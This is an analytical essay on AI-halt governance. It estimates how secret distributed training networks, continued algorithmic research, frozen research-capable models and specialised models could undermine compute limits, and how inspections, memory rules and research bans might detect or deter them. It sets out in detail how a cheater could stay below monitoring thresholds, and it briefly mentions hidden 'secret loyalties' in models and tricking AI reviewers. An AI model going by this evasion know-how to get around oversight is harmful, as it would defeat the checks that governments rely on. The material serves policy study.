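INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 sites with eight H100s each, and the sites spent about 82% of their time computing. Prime Intellect followed it in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, which improved an existing 32-billion-weight model through reinforcement learning. More than 800 machines produced attempts at problems for the model to learn from. This work suits scattered hardware because each machine can do it alone with a slightly outdated copy of the model. The company went back to a centralised set-up for the larger INTELLECT-3.

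Covenant-72B is the largest full run of 2026. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that up to 20 sites took part at a time, each with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips and an ordinary internet connection. The sites alternated between training for 20 minutes and spending about 70 seconds exchanging updates, which they had compressed more than 146-fold. The model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2 70B on MMLU but lower on most of the other tests. Llama 2 70B had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text.

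The comparison favors the new model because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the new model benefited from later improvements in training data. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought users would have been pleased with the new model in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

Orion-100B has more weights than Covenant-72B, but it was only a test of the system. Cruz explains in *Orion-100B* that 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five American data centres trained it for about two days before the developers stopped to save money. Each chip held a slice of the model, and the network ran at about 65% of the speed of chips in one place. Newer runs have not always been larger. The open network that hosted Covenant-72B later produced Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, a model with 10 billion weights, through a public contest that ended in August 2026.

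### How far open networks could grow

The compute used in decentralised training grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or roughly twentyfold a year, according to Epoch AI. The compute used in frontier training grew about fivefold a year. The largest decentralised runs used around 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4's training run, and Epoch AI estimates that closing the gap would take five and a half years if both trends held.

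Epoch AI concludes that open training networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger but probably won't reach the frontier this decade, because they may not attract enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, peaked at 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second. An AI network of that size could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, about as much as GPT-4 took to train. The Bitcoin network suggests that open networks could grow larger than Folding@home. Its equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre of about a gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

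A halt would change this forecast because the frontier would stop moving. At twentyfold growth a year, a network the size of Covenant's would match Grok 4's training compute in about 2.3 years and reach 5 × 10^27 FLOP in about 3.1 years. But growth that fast would require a great many people to openly join illegal training. Covenant-72B used about half the compute that the MIRI draft would allow, so a tenfold increase would exceed the limit. Each of its sites also had about 18 H100-equivalents, enough to require registration.

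Open networks are easy to detect because they need to recruit strangers. Covenant coordinated its run through a public blockchain, which let Lidin and colleagues count at least 70 participants. It relied on rewards to keep them, and had to lengthen the training schedule when fewer sites than planned took part. Governments could prosecute the organisers and block the payments. Some networks might survive this, but they would find it very hard to reach Bitcoin's scale.

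*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from companies that link their own large clusters. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches one such company project, a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. Inspectors would already be monitoring sites of that size. A secret network of small sites would have no single site large enough to attract attention. MIRI has studied that case in the most detail.

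### MIRI's simulation of a secret network

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, built a simulator to estimate what someone could train at sites with no more than 16 H100-equivalents each. The sites have internet connections of 100 megabits a second and up to 740 days to finish. The time limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth starting:

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

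The longest training run worth doing, T, depends on the yearly growth rates of chip performance per dollar, software efficiency and spending. If a run would take longer than T, a developer would do better to start later with better chips, better methods and a larger budget. At recent growth rates, T is about four and a half months. Rahman assumes that a halt would slow yearly growth to 6% for chip performance, 50% for software and 3% for spending, which would make much longer runs worthwhile.

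The simulator then reduces the network's raw compute in two stages:

$$C_{quality} = C_{raw} \times \eta \times \chi$$

The factor η covers the losses from training at separate sites. Exchanging updates infrequently wastes 2% to 10% of the compute, and compressing them wastes about 1%. The largest loss comes from averaging many copies of the model, which can leave a network with the equivalent of as little as 15% of its compute. Rahman illustrates this with two copies that descend into neighbouring valleys, so their average lands on the hill between them. If the sites split the model between them, η also covers the losses from compressing the intermediate results.

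The factor χ reflects each site's small memory, which limits the size of the model. Training a small model on far more text than suits its size wastes compute, because a larger model would have learned more from the same compute.

The table gives the cheapest networks that Rahman found. The second column is the compute after the first reduction, and the fourth is the compute after both. The last column is only an illustration. It gives the chance that at least one site is exposed within two years, assuming that each site independently has a 0.1% chance of exposure each year.

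| Sites | FLOP after losses from training apart | Hardware cost | FLOP adjusted for quality | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^24, just over the MIRI limit | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 0.4% |
| 34 | 10^25 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | 7% |
| 101 | 2.1 × 10^25, as for GPT-4 | $91 million | 7.8 × 10^24 | 18% |
| 625 | 3.8 × 10^25, as for Llama 3.1 405B | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 | 71% |
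| 4,706 | 10^26 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | Over 99% |

The figures support a weaker claim than Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models" below every proposed monitoring threshold. From the second row of the table to the last, the cost rises more than 120-fold, while quality-adjusted compute only triples. The largest network would have about 75,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform about 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in two years in a single data centre. Spread across 4,706 sites, they would perform a twenty-fourth of that, or less than a hundredth after adjusting for quality, which is far short of Grok 4's compute.

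Small networks look more worrying because they could spread existing abilities to more groups. The 34-site network's quality-adjusted compute is slightly more than Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, which scored about as well as Grok 4 on Epoch AI's index. A team with data and methods as good as Moonshot's could therefore come close to the best models of mid-2025 for about $31 million in hardware. This would not add to leakage, because the best models trained before the halt are already well ahead of those models.

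All of these results extrapolate far beyond what anyone has tested. Rahman fitted the main loss factors to experiments with at most 16 billion weights and 16 copies of the model, then applied them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. In one check, Covenant-72B did better than the simulator had predicted. Its compression was almost ten times stronger than Rahman's original setting, with little loss of quality.

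Other assumptions favour the cheater. The simulator assumes that every site finishes each round on time and that the cheater has enough good text. The largest runs would need tens of trillions of tokens of it, more than developers have yet gathered from the open web. Rahman still thinks the networks would cross the legal limits, but is much less sure of the figures above 10^26 FLOP.

### The memory rule

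The simulation led MIRI to amend its draft in April 2026. Any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount on 16 H100s, would have to be registered even if its chips were slow. The original rule counted only computing speed, so a site with older chips could stay below the limit with as much as 4,000 gigabytes of memory. That is enough for a model of about 240 billion weights, compared with about 91 billion for 1,280 gigabytes.

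MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper, published the next month, also gives a factor of five for sites but puts the extra cost of a 10^25 FLOP model at roughly 50%. On the table's assumption, needing 170 sites instead of 34 would raise the chance of exposure from 7% to 29%. The rule would have little effect on legitimate users, since a standard server with eight chips has only 640 gigabytes.

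The rule would not stop the smallest violations, because the two-site network in the table already complies with the memory limit. So does the largest network, whose sites split the model between them. The rule would therefore mainly affect projects between those two sizes.

### Would a secret network come to light?

MIRI argues that a secret network would need "tens of thousands of nodes", with technicians visiting each one to install and maintain it. Any of the technicians could report it, and the draft offers whistleblowers rewards and protection. Inspectors who found one site might then trace the others. Rahman adds that a distributed project needs far more staff than a single data centre of the same power, and that auditors would notice a private company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on chips.

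This is a strong argument against very large networks, but smaller ones could also break the law. In Rahman's simulation, two sites would be enough to exceed the MIRI limit and 34 would be enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. A few trusted people could maintain either network. Even the largest network in the table has fewer than 5,000 sites.

Rahman also rates whistleblower programmes as highly effective against private groups but gives them a low rating against states, because one country's programme cannot easily reach insiders in another. The memory limit, short-notice inspections and chip registries that verify location are rated "medium" against states, the highest rating any measure gets against them. Monitoring internet traffic gets a very low rating against everyone.

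Finding one site would not necessarily expose the network. Rahman concedes that inspectors might be unable to prove that a small cluster belonged to one. Some recent methods also let training continue when a site drops out, so Rahman recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. The United States and Russia carried out 18 inspections a year under their last nuclear arms treaty, and the MIRI draft allows 20 in each country. At that rate, inspectors could follow up tips but could not search thousands of buildings.

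A state would have little reason to build such a network, though. Keeping each site to 16 chips helps someone who wants every site to look lawful, but a government running a secret project would already be breaking the agreement. It could use a few dozen larger sites, lose about half of its compute instead of nearly all of it, and employ far fewer people. Networks of tiny sites are therefore mainly a danger from companies and private groups, against whom MIRI's measures work best.

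A distributed project still has to obtain chips, and it needs more of them than a centralised one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for data centres, partly because distributed training would let many sites act as one. Chips that report their own location would help most, but existing chips cannot do so reliably, and Rahman expects this to remain true for as long as they are in use.

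Low-communication methods also weaken the proposed slow-cable safeguard for declared data centres, since training can now work with much less bandwidth. For the safeguard to be effective, the cables would have to be very slow. In Rahman's simulation of a 10^25 FLOP run at 16-chip sites, cutting each connection from 100 megabits a second to 30 raises the hardware cost from $31 million to $119 million, and cutting it to 10 raises the cost to $2.8 billion. Inspectors could impose such limits on data centres they monitor, but not on millions of ordinary internet customers.

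Better algorithms would steadily reduce the number of sites a secret network needs. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, it would take about a year and a half before two sites could train a model as good as the 34-site network's. If it improved by 50% a year, as Rahman assumes it would during a halt, it would take about four years.

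## Algorithmic research during a halt

Researchers could keep improving training methods during a halt without any of the large runs that a treaty would ban. A better method would help everyone who was still training, whether in a secret project, an exempt laboratory or a company working just under the limit. Rahman assumed that training efficiency would grow by 50% a year during a halt, which on a logarithmic scale is a little over a third of the historical pace of threefold a year. The figure is a guess, and a better estimate would depend on what researchers need to find new methods and whether a ban could stop them.

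### How better methods replace chips

Better methods reduce a model's errors further for the same training FLOP. A mixture of experts, for example, can hold more weights than an ordinary model without doing more computation per word. Better procedures for adjusting the weights let training finish in fewer steps. Developers can also remove garbled and repetitive text so that the model learns more from each page. Some methods shorten a run without reducing its FLOP. These would help a secret project with few chips, although they would not change the FLOP counted toward a limit. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* distinguishes methods that save time from methods that save FLOP.

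Some of the largest recent gains came from post-training. Epoch AI's research index, *AI software progress*, describes reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer on some benchmarks. It also notes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Ho and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 on their scale and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of progress at the frontier.

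To separate the effect of methods from the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues fitted this equation:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

C is a model's capability, F its training compute, k the capability that extra compute buys, and b the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three generations of LLaMA models and got an average of 0.168, so ten times the compute raises capability by about 0.39 units. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

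$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

Because k is part of an exponent, small errors in it change the answer greatly. The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether k comes from LLaMA 2, where it is 0.20, or LLaMA 3.1, where it is 0.12. The equation also assumes that a better method is worth the same at every scale, which Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test. The forecast depends on that assumption because a halt would hold most runs to a small scale.

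### The pace before a halt

The historical threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a summary of a 2024 study that Ho also led. The study compared 231 models by how well they predicted text and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14 months). That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year (interval 1.8 to 5.3).

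*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found a similar rate by measuring how fast the price of running a model with a given benchmark score had fallen. To adjust for competition between companies and cheaper chips, it looked only at open models and divided out the decline in hardware prices, which left a fall of about threefold a year. This rate measures the cost of using models, and developers' growing skill at distilling big models into small ones may explain part of it.

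Estimates based on newer models are higher. Ho and colleagues estimate about a sixfold gain a year, and Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best methods at each date, whether or not they were the most capable, and found a ninefold yearly gain, with a range from 3 to 40. MIRI's estimates of 16- to 60-fold are the least secure. A commenter on MIRI's post argued that Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3 drove the result, because their developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison. The commenter accepted that such rapid catching up happens, but expected the method to agree with earlier work if MIRI removed those models.

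Three- to tenfold a year covers the better-supported estimates. The low end describes pre-training and the high end includes post-training.

### What researchers can do with eight chips

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) reports evidence that much algorithmic research does not need a large data centre, so limits on chips might not restrict it. Barnett's 2025 study traced the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers had developed about half of them with less than eight H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s cost roughly $250,000 in 2025 and would do that much work in about three days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

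The MIRI draft would allow most of this work. By Scher's reading of the same data, about two-thirds of the innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide, the draft's limit for unregistered clusters, and about two-thirds needed less than 10^22 FLOP, its limit for unapproved training.

The evidence on scale seems to conflict with this. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on scale. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grows with scale. Scher adds that people in the industry report many ideas that work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so developers need bigger tests to know which to use.

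Both findings can be true because they describe different stages of the work. A researcher can invent and try out a method on eight chips, but a company needs many more to learn whether it will help a frontier model. Barnett counted the compute used to develop each innovation, left out this later testing, and looked at methods that had already succeeded. Suppose twenty ideas look promising in small tests and two of them work at scale. Both successful ideas began on a few chips, but nobody with only those chips could have known which two would work.

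Half of the innovations may also account for much less than half of the progress, because the count gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A estimated that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, without explaining the figure. Gundlach's study of "speedruns", contests to train a small model to a set standard as fast as possible, suggests that some discoveries made at small scale carry over to larger models. Most of the gains in the medium-sized contest came from scaling up methods from the small one. But both contests were tiny compared with frontier training, and the transfer happened in essentially one step.

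A limit on compute would therefore slow research without stopping it. People with small clusters would keep producing candidate methods, but large-scale testing would be scarce. A secret state project with 10,000 chips could do some of that testing, drawing its candidates from work published by researchers who obeyed every rule.

### Frozen models as researchers

During a halt, people could also lawfully run existing AI models that can do research, and each copy would add to the labour available for finding better methods.

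METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks to examine how much such help already matters there, and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had accelerated 1.9-fold since October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR judged overall that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier pace, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively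 attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

If compute did not cause the acceleration, progress from methods must have sped up by more than overall progress did. On Ho and colleagues' scale, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, about 0.30 from methods and 0.25 from compute. If the total doubled to 1.10 and compute still contributed 0.25, methods would have to contribute 0.85, nearly three times as much as before. With METR's lower figure of a 1.4-fold acceleration, the contribution of methods would rise 1.7-fold. This calculation is rough, because Anthropic measured progress on its own version of Epoch AI's index and METR covered mainly tasks with clear answers.

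Public scores show a similar change. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in September 2026, 8 points above GPT-5.5. That gain took five months, while the previous 8-point gain took eight. OpenAI may have used more compute for the newer model, and the index scores have error margins of several points.

The METR study has serious gaps. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, some put the speed-up as high as twelvefold, according to EconoTimes, but METR gave these answers little weight.

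OpenAI has measured which parts of research its AI agents can do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. OpenAI published a second study, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, in November. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running models.

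These figures suggest that AI currently speeds up well-defined work more than it replaces the people who direct it. EconoTimes reports METR's finding that AI systems had not yet done major, high-impact training work on their own. If a halt froze models in December 2026, they would be fast assistants to the people still doing research. A ban that stopped most of those people from doing research would also remove most of the models' benefit.

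That would change if the halt came later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica, and OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A halt after such a system existed would leave capable AI researchers that anyone with the weights and enough chips could copy. Models may already be close to that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

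Some researchers expect automated AI research to speed itself up. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could improve AI software fast enough to overcome diminishing returns. The first systems able to fully automate AI development could then produce dramatically better ones within months, on a fixed stock of chips. Those chips can run only a limited number of experiments at once, and each new generation takes months to train, but Forethought thinks more efficient methods could get around both obstacles. Epoch AI has published doubts about this. A July 2026 report points out that millions of virtual researchers would still have to divide their work and combine the results, and a 2025 newsletter calls the data behind the debate shakier than most people realise.

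A halt would interrupt this loop at the training step. A new method produces a better automated researcher only after somebody uses it to train a better model, and the large training runs would be illegal. Runs below the limit could still complete the loop once they produced models better than the best ones from before the halt. A secret project with enough chips could too, but its automated researchers would use chips that the project also needed for experiments. OpenAI's heaviest users spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, according to Udinmwen.

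### Proposals to ban the research itself

MIRI wants to restrict research because of this gap in chip controls. Its draft divides restricted research into work that governments would monitor and work that they would ban. The banned work would include methods that make AI more capable and methods that make verification harder, such as better ways to train across scattered sites. Scher catalogued 28 mechanisms that other countries could use to check that a government was enforcing such a ban.

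| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower rewards, interviews, international search warrants, sting operations |
| Declared organisations, such as former frontier developers | 12 | AI that reviews code, resident auditors, review of papers before publication |
| Monitored chips | 5 | Checks for new training methods, scans of what models are asked to do, lists of approved models |
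| The spread of tools and knowledge | 3 | Limits on models that can do AI research, better security for algorithms and data |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective against secret projects, and both already exist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Researchers also need to write down their ideas and results, so a search warrant could turn up evidence long after an experiment.

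Scher favours automated review for declared organisations. An AI would read a company's code and experiment logs and report only likely violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would have to check that the review took place every time and that nobody had tricked the AI.

Scher also thinks checking the training code used on monitored chips would be especially valuable. A group might discover a new method on a small hidden cluster, but it would want a large cluster to get the full benefit. Inspectors would compare the code for any run on a large declared cluster with a list of methods known before the halt. An unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research somewhere. The check would not catch a group that used the method only in a large secret data centre.

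Frozen models need separate controls. Cloud operators could scan users' requests and models' answers for banned research, much as AI companies already scan for other misuse. They could also restrict chips to running approved models. Scher warns that users may disguise their requests, and that digital locks on films and music, the nearest precedent for approved lists, have a poor record. Limiting code to 5% of a new model's training data could make it less useful for research, but governments have no reliable way to prove that a model lacks an ability. All of these controls depend on monitored chips, and running a model takes few chips. Once AI can do the research, Scher writes, a violator needs only compute, so hidden data centres are the hardest problem.

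### How far research might fall

Scher expects a criminal ban to cut total effort on frontier AI research to about 1–10% of its earlier level, because companies would stop funding the work and most people would avoid a stigmatized crime. Scher has separately guessed that if the top 500 researchers stopped work, progress in frontier algorithms would fall to perhaps 33% of its current rate. No data support either figure. Scher calls the first informal, speculative and sensitive to whether enforcement is credible, and the second an uncertain gut estimate.

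The first guess is about effort after a general ban, and the second is about progress if 500 people leave and everyone else carries on. Progress could fall less than effort, because the people who remain could pursue the best ideas first. If progress followed the square root of effort, as it does for compute under the square-root rule, 10% of the effort would produce about 32% of the progress and 1% would produce 10%. The table converts these rates of progress into yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency.

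| Speed of research, relative to normal | Basis | Yearly gain if normal is 3× | Yearly gain if normal is 10× | Ten-year gain if normal is 3× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% of effort, progress in proportion | 1.01× | 1.02× | 1.1× |
| 10% | 10% of effort in proportion, or 1% by the square root | 1.12× | 1.26× | 3× |
| About 33% | 10% of effort by the square root, or no top 500 | 1.4× | 2.1× | About 35× |
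| 100% | No restrictions | 3× | 10× | 59,000× |

Rahman's assumption of 50% a year is close to the 1.4-fold figure. Over a decade, research at a tenth of normal speed would produce a threefold gain, compared with a 35-fold gain at a third of normal speed. Both of Scher's guesses could be too low if the halt began after AI had automated much of the research, because progress would then depend less on how many people were willing to do it.

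### Objections to a research ban

Nobody has written a workable definition of the research to ban. Scher's paper does not attempt one, and Scher has conceded elsewhere that MIRI does not have a good operational definition. Research is hard to separate by application, since a better procedure for adjusting weights would improve both a model that reads X-rays and a general-purpose one. A narrow rule would miss new approaches to AI that don't resemble today's, while a broad one would criminalise much of computer science. Scher suggests that researchers at high-risk organisations register their plans beforehand, which would prevent accidental violations and leave deliberate ones without an excuse. But officials would have to predict where a project might lead, which Scher admits is inherently difficult.

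The more serious objection is that limits on publication would restrict free inquiry. As precedents for such limits, Scher cites the American law that makes nuclear weapon designs secret from the moment someone creates them, and a 1951 act that lets the government block publication of patent applications. Those laws cover a small body of knowledge with few civilian uses, whereas AI methods are used in ordinary products and taught in university courses. Scher warns that governments could misuse the controls for political repression and surveillance, or suppress legitimate research. When a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted such limits, Daniel Kokotajlo objected that restricting speech would also damage public understanding of AI's dangers. He was open to stricter rules if governments wanted them and someone found a way to reduce that harm.

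The commenter saw the damage to research as the purpose. Most advances in AI came from researchers who published their discoveries, as Google did with the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses. Stopping such publication would slow the whole field. The United States has controlled knowledge of military radar since the Second World War, but this is a limited precedent because governments imposed those controls to keep an advantage over rivals, who continued their own research.

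A research ban could end open conferences, company research departments and commercial funding within months, because they are public and the people involved have a lot to lose. It would do much less to stop a government's own scientists or a few committed people with eight chips. Scher expects poorly funded researchers to progress slowly, if at all, unless they find a new approach to AI. If that approach needed little compute, it would weaken every limit on chips.

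### The case for keeping research open

Plan A takes the opposite approach and asks developers to publish their research. A METR researcher writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that under "total research transparency" anyone could see the code, designs and results that an AI company's own researchers see, and could run the same experiments. Companies would still protect the weights and their customers' data. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo named buying time and research transparency as the plan's first two principles.

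The argument for open research is mainly about safety. METR currently has to decide in advance what to ask AI companies and justify each question, and the companies can redact their answers. The METR researcher compares this to checking a building's security without its blueprints. With open research, thousands of outside experts could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about, and rival companies' staff could spot rule violations as they happened. Companies would also find it harder to hide a secret loyalty in a model that governments relied on. The researcher concedes that the policy would destroy enormously valuable trade secrets and erase much of the United States' lead over China, and expects the world to settle for something more limited.

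Another commenter on the AI Futures Project's post argued that openness would also make the deal between governments more stable. If the United States and China watched each other's laboratories but published nothing, both would learn of an extremely efficient algorithm, and each could then run it in secret. Plan A responds to the faster progress that openness brings by having the two governments steer developers towards gains from larger training runs, which the governments can count, and away from gains in algorithms. The planners think algorithms are information and would spread regardless of the rules.

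That answer doesn't work for a full halt, which would ban the larger runs. Published methods would be the main source of progress, and people with hidden or exempt chips would be best placed to use them. Open research would also do less for safety, because developers would train few new models for outsiders to examine. It therefore suits a managed slowdown much better than a halt. A third position is to leave research unrestricted but cut the supply of chips so severely that research slows. One supporter of that policy thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, which would require most algorithmic progress to depend on large-scale computing.

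## Specialised models outside a halt on general-purpose AI

Even a halt that banned research on general-purpose AI would probably let people keep building AI for a single kind of job, such as forecasting the weather or designing medicines. This work has obvious benefits, and few people expect a weather model to turn into a superintelligence. But it uses the same chips and many of the same methods as general-purpose training, so governments would have to decide which projects count as specialised.

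### How the proposals define narrow AI

Scher and colleagues exempt some narrow AI work but do not define it. The compute limits in their draft treaty cover any process that adjusts a model's weights, so a weather model trained above 10^24 FLOP would be banned, as would a chatbot of that size. The draft makes two exceptions. Research on particular applications is "permitted and encouraged" if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities", and the listed fields include drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks. The treaty's technical body may also exempt activities from the compute limits if it considers them safe, or presume approval for their medium-sized runs. The draft treats any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer's stated purpose. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition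 of AI may be broad enough to include spellcheckers.

European law comes closer to a working definition. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from a text description. That is roughly the amount of compute developers use to train a model with a billion weights. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

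The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech, trained with 10^24 FLOP, meets both conditions because it produces text, but the Commission would still call it narrow because it does one job. A chess or weather model trained with the same amount of compute fails the test because it produces neither language nor pictures. The Commission's guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU uses the definition mainly to assign duties such as documentation. Misclassifying a model would be far more serious in a halt, where the definition could determine whether a training run was a crime.

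Governments elsewhere have done less. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found a definition in only five of the twenty binding instruments it examined, and most definitions describe what a model produces, with little about how broad its abilities are. Singapore's framework is based on output alone, so it covers a small tool that generates content but not a broadly capable model that generates none.

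In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequence data using more than 10^23 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The order's general reporting limit was 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times higher. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### How much compute specialised models use

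Biology models come closest to the proposed limits. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute in California and its partners released in early 2025, learned to predict the next letter in 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, much as a language model predicts the next word. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, estimate its training at 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP, more than twice the MIRI limit. The table adds their estimates for two protein models and figures for four models from other fields. The figures for the weather and robot models assume the chips ran at their full rated speed, so the true numbers are lower.

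| Model | Field | Training FLOP | Compared with the MIRI limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 (2025) | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 2.3 times |
| ESM3 (2024) | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1.1 times |
| xTrimo (2024) | Proteins | 6 × 10^23 | 60% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (2024) | Images | 5 × 10^22 | 5% |
| OpenVLA (2024) | Robot control | Up to 2.4 × 10^22, on top of a language model | 2% |
| GraphCast (2023) | Weather | Up to 2 × 10^22 | 2% |
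| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (2025) | Mathematical proofs | 3.3 × 10^24 for the language model it started from | 3.3 times |

Most specialised models use far less training compute than Evo 2. Epoch AI catalogued 1,196 biology models released since September 2024, a few of them general language models. Where developers disclosed enough to estimate compute, training runs ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest biology runs were about a hundred times smaller than frontier ones. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that training compute for the largest protein and DNA language models had grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021. Starting from Evo 2's compute, that rate would take the largest models past 10^25 FLOP in about 14 months and past 10^27 in under five years. The newer catalogue, which runs into 2026, shows no sign of a jump beyond 10^24.

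A compute limit would slow AI progress in biology less than progress in general-purpose AI, because biology models depend less on compute. Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data holds the field back more than compute does. The protein-design company Profluent says its models improve predictably with scale, as language models do, but its founder told Fortune (2025) that data drives most of the gain and that protein data is not close to running out. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) reports that the drug-design company Isomorphic Labs credits private data and methods for large gains in its latest system.

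The field also advanced in 2025 and 2026 without very large training runs. The University of Washington's RFdiffusion3, a protein-design tool from December 2025, does the work of several earlier tools and runs about ten times faster than its predecessor. In 2026 Biohub, a research organisation that had taken over the maker of ESM3, released a new family of protein language models and used them to design proteins that bound to chosen targets in laboratory tests.

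Developers could train weather and image models with more compute even under the strictest limit, judging by the older examples in the table, though newer models are probably larger. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which trained for about four weeks on 32 chips, beat the best conventional forecasting system on about 90% of the measures its developers tested. A developer could repeat that training run about fifty times before reaching 10^24 FLOP.

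### Does specialised work advance general AI?

Specialised models add to leakage only if they help someone build a better general-purpose model. They could do so by producing a new architecture or training method that also works for general-purpose models, as happened with the transformer. Google researchers introduced it in 2017 as a better way to translate between languages, and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. It now underlies almost every general-purpose model. A halt that exempted translation as a narrow application would have let that research continue.

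Evo 2, a recent DNA model, is a candidate for specialised work that could carry over to general-purpose AI. Its architecture, StripedHyena 2, trained 1.3 times as fast as a comparable transformer on sequences of about 16,000 letters and three times as fast on sequences of a million. People and ideas clearly move between the two fields, since one of the architecture's designers also worked at Liquid AI, which builds general-purpose models, and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman was a core contributor to Evo 2.

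However, the evidence that this method would help a chatbot is weak. Brixi and colleagues measured its quality on DNA, which has a four-letter alphabet, and the largest speed gains came at lengths that few texts reach. Evo 2 also used many techniques from language models, such as training on short passages before long ones. A frontier developer would want to test the new architecture on text at large scale before relying on it, and a halt would forbid those tests. Under the MIRI draft, a run like Evo 2 would need approval for its novel architecture as well as its size, because medium-sized runs may use only listed techniques.

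Even modest spillover from specialised research would matter in a long halt. At historical rates, algorithms account for about 41% of the growth in effective compute. If specialised research kept general methods improving at a tenth of their normal speed, this would add about 4 percentage points of leakage for anyone with enough chips to use the results. The one-tenth figure is a guess, and it would be far too low if specialised research led to another discovery like the transformer.

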